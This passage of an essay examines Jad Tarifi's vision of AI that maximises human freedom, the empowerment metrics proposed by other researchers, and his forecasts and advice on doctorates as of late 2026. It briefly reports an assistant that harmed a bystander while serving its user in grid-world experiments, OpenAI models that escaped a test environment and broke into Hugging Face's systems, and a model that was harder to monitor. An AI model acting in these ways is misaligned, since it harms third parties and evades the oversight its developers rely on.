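where the sum runs over all the goals. Squaring C gives more weight to a few dependable options than to many unreliable ones. The AI doesn't have to guess anyone's actual goals, though it does need a good model of how people behave when they have a given goal.

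Heitzig and Potham then combine people with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the score penalises inequality. Take ξ = 1 and two people with 3 bits each. The sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so P is 2. If one rises to 5 bits while the other falls to 1, their total is still 6 bits, but P drops to about 0.9. If one of them falls below 2 bits, no gain to the other can bring P back to 2, however large it is.

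Heitzig and Potham give a clear answer to a question Tarifi leaves open, which is how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Their answer differs sharply from his ideal, because he wants agency to grow without limit, while they give almost no weight to extra power for people who already have a great deal. It still depends on a moral choice, since someone has to set ξ, but critics can see the number and argue about it.

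They argue that an AI with this objective would have reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They support this with theory and simplified situations, and leave tests of the approach to a companion paper. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), concluded only that such an aim "might" be beneficial and safer than giving an AI a utility function directly.

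The choice of whom to empower matters because helping one person can reduce another's empowerment. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to raise one user's empowerment in simple grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The training objective did not reward harming the bystander, but it did not count the bystander's empowerment either. The assistant could move boxes, and a box that cleared the user's way might block the bystander's. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds.

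Their everyday example is an AI that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team has nowhere to meet. Tarifi's personal agents could cause the same problem if each gave its owner much higher priority than the shared aim.

Tarifi wants agents to count everyone's freedom, so these results do not refute him. The simulated people also followed fixed rules, whereas a real bystander might complain or push the box back. One finding supports him. In identical layouts, the amount of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues mention, but did not study, an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment, weighted by λ, to the user's. Tarifi's economy would need a λ for every pair of strangers, and people would have good reason to dispute the values.

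### The Supernet and the work left for people

Tarifi would then connect AGI to the physical world through the Supernet, which Danaylov describes as a global network of AI agents that coordinate factories, robots, laboratories, homes and infrastructure to carry out people's intentions. For example, if a person asked for a wheelchair suited to a steep village, one agent would design it, another would find the materials, and a nearby factory would build and deliver it.

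The notes for Tarifi's August 2025 conversation with AI and the Future of Work mention "recursive superfactories" but don't explain them. The closest Integral AI came to an explanation is in *Integral AI Unveils Genesis*, which predicted networks of superfactories that make custom robots on demand, "completely autonomously". The word "recursive" suggests that some of those robots would build more factories, so production could grow without much human labour. Tarifi said Genesis would be limited only by "physics below and morality above". The physical limits would still leave a good deal of scarcity, since robots need land, metal and energy.

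Tarifi's society would still have prices, although people often call such a society post-scarcity. Open Library's description of his book *The Rise of Superintelligence* (2024) rejects "utopian dreams of effortless abundance", and his economy would be pointless if nothing had a price. He claims that prices would serve a different purpose. When machines do most of the work, labour costs little, and the main cost of an action is its effect on other people.

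In this society, people would be the "vital compass" that gives AGI's abilities context and meaning. They would choose what to make, study and explore, and Tarifi also puts great weight on human bonds. They could earn income from actions that increase freedom, such as teaching a child or restoring a river. That leaves out people who can do very little, including infants and those with severe dementia. Tarifi could reply that caring for them increases freedom, so other people would be paid to do it. Those needing care would then depend on the measure giving enough weight to their freedom, which is a good reason to prefer a formula that favours the least powerful.

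### Starting with small groups

Romero asked for the steps that would lead to this society and said he was sceptical of utopias. "Me too," Tarifi answered. He said the future was too open for him to predict even a year ahead, so he offered principles instead of a timetable. A group large enough to support a local economy could agree on its own prices and let its agents follow the freedom principle, and anyone could join. He expects the system to become more attractive as it grows, outperform its rivals and eventually persuade governments.

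A voluntary start is a sensible way to test the idea, because a bad price would hurt few people and members could leave. But the people most eager to join would be those who expect to be paid, while those facing heavy charges would stay out, so the group would owe more than it collected. It also could not charge a factory upstream whose owner had not joined, so it would miss many of the externalities it was meant to price.

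For now, Tarifi is trying to spread the idea through his book, talks and a planned website. He does not assume that people will choose well. "We could all die tomorrow," he told Acronym, warning that if humanity makes poor choices "the universe would recycle us". A small group of volunteers offers little protection, since someone outside it could still ask another AGI for a weapon. Preventing this would mean applying the universal rules to people who never agreed to them, but Tarifi told Romero that freedom forced on people is not freedom.

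## How have his predictions and his advice on degrees held up?

Tarifi does not appear to have named a year for AGI or superintelligence in any interview since 2023. He told Romero that nobody could know what would happen even a year ahead, and his explanation to Acronym was that quantum mechanics leaves the future "completely open-ended". Most of his forecasts therefore describe where AI is heading without giving a date. The clearest exception is his advice to students in August 2025, which depends on what AI will be able to do by the early 2030s.

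### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

On *AI and the Future of Work* in July 2023, Turchin asked Tarifi what then seemed like science fiction but would be commonplace in two or three years. Tarifi said "we're really approaching AGI" and compared prediction to looking past the event horizon of a black hole. But he named robots, assistants that understand a person's surroundings through a camera or headset, and automated science, and expected all three to make up a growing share of the economy.

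That window closed in July 2026. Automated science has probably come furthest, at least in research on AI itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Tarifi was thinking more of research on drugs and materials, which requires physical experiments. Robots that carry out any spoken request, his "magic wand", had not become common.

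By December 2024 he sounded surer. Danaylov, who blogs as Socrates, wrote in *Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI* (2024) that the company believed all the components of AGI now existed. The claim is hard to test, because the components could all exist and still take years to combine. It is also in some tension with Tarifi's admission to Romero at about the same time that Integral's active learning was still simple.

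In an interview that Romero released as a podcast on 6 January 2025, three months before the printed transcript, Tarifi said he expected a much more general version "in the next few weeks". Integral announced Genesis in February, which was roughly on time if Genesis was the system he meant, but the company has yet to publish results.

The notice for one of his book talks, Freedom Series Tour's *A Vision for Humanity's Future*, describes the dawn of AGI as "a pivotal moment in human history". That may well be true, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

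### The new architecture

In 2023, Tarifi told Turchin that the transformer was "very poorly designed". He said money could take it a long way in language, but the approach "breaks down" when a model has to combine several kinds of data, especially three or more. Large developers have since built models, including Gemini, that handle text, images, sound and video. Tarifi was wrong about this, or at least badly underestimated how far money could take the transformer.

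He also said that Integral could shrink a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) about tenfold with similar performance. That didn't require a new architecture. Meta had shown in February 2023 that an ordinary transformer with 13 billion parameters could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, mainly because it was trained on more text.

His milder predictions from January 2025 have held up better. He said that progress in generative AI would not stall, that transformers would keep improving, and that models would increasingly learn from their own reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fits much of this. Axios reports that it was the company's largest training run, using more than 100,000 AI chips, and the first in which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training.

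Danaylov described Integral's December 2025 announcement as a break with the era of scaling up LLMs. Nine months later, the model that people were calling AGI came from a very large training run at a very large company. Tarifi can fairly say he expected the big labs to get this far at great expense. He also expected his own design to get there cheaply, but there is still no public evidence for that.

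### The dispute over AGI in September 2026

Brockman ended his briefing on Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of LLMs, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The research firm Forrester describes the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived but thinks much less of the achievement than he does.

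In August 2025, before assessing Astra, Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It considers Astra's tool-building strong, its learning just good enough and its collaboration limited. Forrester thinks Marcus has moved the goalposts, because several of the ten requirements he has set in a bet look more like superintelligence.

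The best evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games that are easy for people but have been very hard for AI. Earlier leading models scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and wrote its own code libraries while playing. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory.

This is much better public evidence of learning unseen skills, the first part of Tarifi's definition, than Integral has offered for its own model. But Astra loses what it has learned when the run ends. Tarifi's definition does not explicitly require a system to remember a skill, though he clearly wants it to, and a system that has to keep relearning a job would be less useful to employers. The near-perfect score also depended on a memory system that people built, while Integral's version of the definition rules out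 human intervention.

Astra has a weaker case on safety. OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company delayed the release for more safety tests and acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This evidence falls well short of showing that Astra learns without unintended side effects, though it doesn't prove that the model causes harm when it learns a skill.

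Astra fails the energy condition badly if its original training counts. At 700 watts each, 100,000 chips use about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what a hundred people use in their first eighteen years. If only the energy spent on a new game counts, Astra might pass, but there is no public figure for that. So Astra partly meets Tarifi's first condition and has not been shown to meet the second. Whether it meets the third depends on which energy use counts, and he has never specified that.

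### The advice to students

Tarifi made his most widely reported forecast in August 2025, when he told Business Insider that AI itself would "be gone" before anyone starting a doctorate then could finish it. He said that applying AI to robotics would also be solved by then. Shibu (2025), in *A Ex-Google AI Pioneer Says Getting a Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence Is ...*, takes him to mean that most of AI's problems will be solved in the five to seven years a doctorate takes. A student who started that autumn would finish between 2030 and 2032.

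Business Today's *'Don't bother with a PhD'* (2025) quotes Tarifi as saying that doctorates were for "weird people" prepared to give up five years and endure "a lot of pain". He said nobody should take one without being obsessed with the field. Those who were unsure should default to "no" and live in the world, where they would learn faster. He made an exception for AI for biology, which was still at a very early stage.

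Tarifi also criticized professional degrees. He said that what students learn in medical school is "so outdated and based on memorization" and that people who take such long degrees risk throwing away eight years. He suggested that they meditate, see their friends and get to know themselves emotionally. In a statement to Fortune, he said that higher education "as we know it" was close to obsolete and that young people should cultivate agency, emotional awareness and strong human bonds. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time* (Fore, 2026) repeats a story that Fortune first ran on 18 August 2025, so the February 2026 article is not a new forecast.

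Some of this is good advice whatever happens to AI, since a doctorate has always been a poor choice for people who don't much care about the subject. The rest treats three separate claims as one: that AI will do the work, that the knowledge will become outdated, and that the degree will not pay. The coverage added to the confusion. The headline of Al-Sibai's *Founder of Google's Generative AI Team Says Don't Even Bother ...* is that AI will destroy legal and medical careers before students can graduate, but the complaint she quotes from Tarifi is about what medical schools teach. Neither she nor Fore quotes any argument from him about law.

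### Will AI do the work?

Tarifi's case looks much better than it did in 2025, when Al-Sibai could call AI "very bad at lawyering and even worse at doctoring". In October 2026 Microsoft AI published a study in Science, summarised in its *Building Medical Superintelligence*, that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis. The AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%.

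Generalists would normally send the hardest cases to a specialist, so the first comparison makes the machine look somewhat better than it should. The second is harder to dismiss. But diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, and a simulation doesn't test operating on patients or giving them bad news. Business Today quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that AI might help with diagnosis but that people would not want a machine to do everything, with nursing as an example.

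There is less evidence on law. OpenAI showed Astra formatting a contract, which is closer to clerical work than to legal judgement. According to Shibu, the venture capitalist Victor Lazarte predicted in 2025 that within three years AI would take over the entry-level jobs that usually go to new law graduates, a period that ends in 2028.

AI research is the field where Tarifi's deadline looks most plausible. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose by 23 percentage points in seven months. At that pace, it would approach 100% in early 2028, at least two years before a doctoral student who started in 2025 could expect to graduate. Progress may not stay that steady, and success rates varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Success on short, ready-made tasks also does not measure the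 ability to find a question worth several years of work, which a doctorate is supposed to teach.

His exception for biology may not last as long as he thought. Astra set records on several biology evaluations at its launch, according to Axios. Biologists probably still have more time than programmers because laboratory experiments are slow, but his advice depended on general models taking longer to reach the field.

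Robotics has further to go. In its launch demonstrations, Astra worked only on a screen, where it laid out a circuit board, built a 3D city and filled in a draft tax return. Specialised machines can be very productive. According to a Fortune headline from June 2026, the entrepreneur Marc Lore's robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour, against 45 for a person. But a general-purpose robot should be able to learn other jobs too, and in March 2026 Tarifi was still describing a robot that teaches itself to make coffee as the next step. Even if researchers solve the problem by 2032, the latest date his prediction allows, the factories he has described will need years to install the technology.

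### Will the knowledge go stale?

Tarifi is right that medical students memorise a great deal that software can look up. But the physicians in Microsoft's experiment could look things up and still got most of the hard cases wrong, which suggests that memory was not their main problem. They also had to choose the right questions and tests and work out what the answers meant. A medical school could cut memorisation sharply and still need years to teach those skills and the judgement to know when the machine is wrong.

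Tarifi's own career is a good counterexample to his advice on degrees. He finished his doctorate in 2012, five years before the transformer appeared, and his company still builds on his doctoral ideas about the neocortex. If he is right about Integral's technology, his doctorate has kept its value even though transformers have since upended the field.

### Will the degree pay?

A degree can pay even when a machine does much of the work, because the law restricts who may practise. US states require doctors to have a medical degree, and most require a law degree before the bar exam. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $151,000 for lawyers and at least $239,000 for physicians, and expected employment in both professions to grow slowly until 2034. Those figures predate the strongest models, and regulators could loosen the rules or let one doctor supervise far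 more patients.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medical student pays $300,000 in fees and gives up $50,000 a year in wages for eight years, a total of $700,000. If she then earns $150,000 a year more than she would have without the degree, she breaks even after less than five years of practice, ignoring interest. Had she started in 2025, that would be around 2038. Her decision therefore depends on doctors' pay between 2033 and 2038, but Tarifi's forecast is about what AI can do and stops at about 2032. He also says that nobody can see a year ahead, so he should be more careful about telling her not to apply.

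The usual figure on where AI PhDs go to work is old. Fore cites MIT for the finding that about 70% of new AI PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023, up from 20% two decades earlier. This shows strong demand at the time, but not that employers were paying for the degree itself. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told Fortune that a student of his with no professional experience had left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. He saw "no reason to force them to keep going" when students can already get the job they want. Hoffmann partly concedes Tarifi's point, though the student had to start a doctorate to get the offer.

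An Amazon scientist who finished a doctorate in 2023 gives the opposite advice in Briefly's *I am an AI scientist at Amazon Web Services*, that it is not too late to start one. The scientist was hired after a summer internship at Amazon, shortly before the company froze hiring, so timing also helped.

Some educators reject the argument entirely. In *The "AI Jobs Cliff"*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, Mawhorter (2026) responds to the general claim that AI will take most white-collar jobs and make college worthless for most people. He lists this claim among the harms of the "AI Hype Movement". He says that people who like AI seldom make it unless they run a company, because it means admitting that the technology will be disastrous for society. Tarifi, who runs a company, instead presents the change as a chance to become more human. Mawhorter does agree that tuition is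 "ludicrously high".

Following his advice carries risks for patients as well as students. Al-Sibai pointed out that a shortage of physicians is already looming, and that patients will suffer if would-be doctors stay away from medical school and AI progress then stalls. If a country discovered the mistake in 2032, it would need most of another decade to train the missing doctors.
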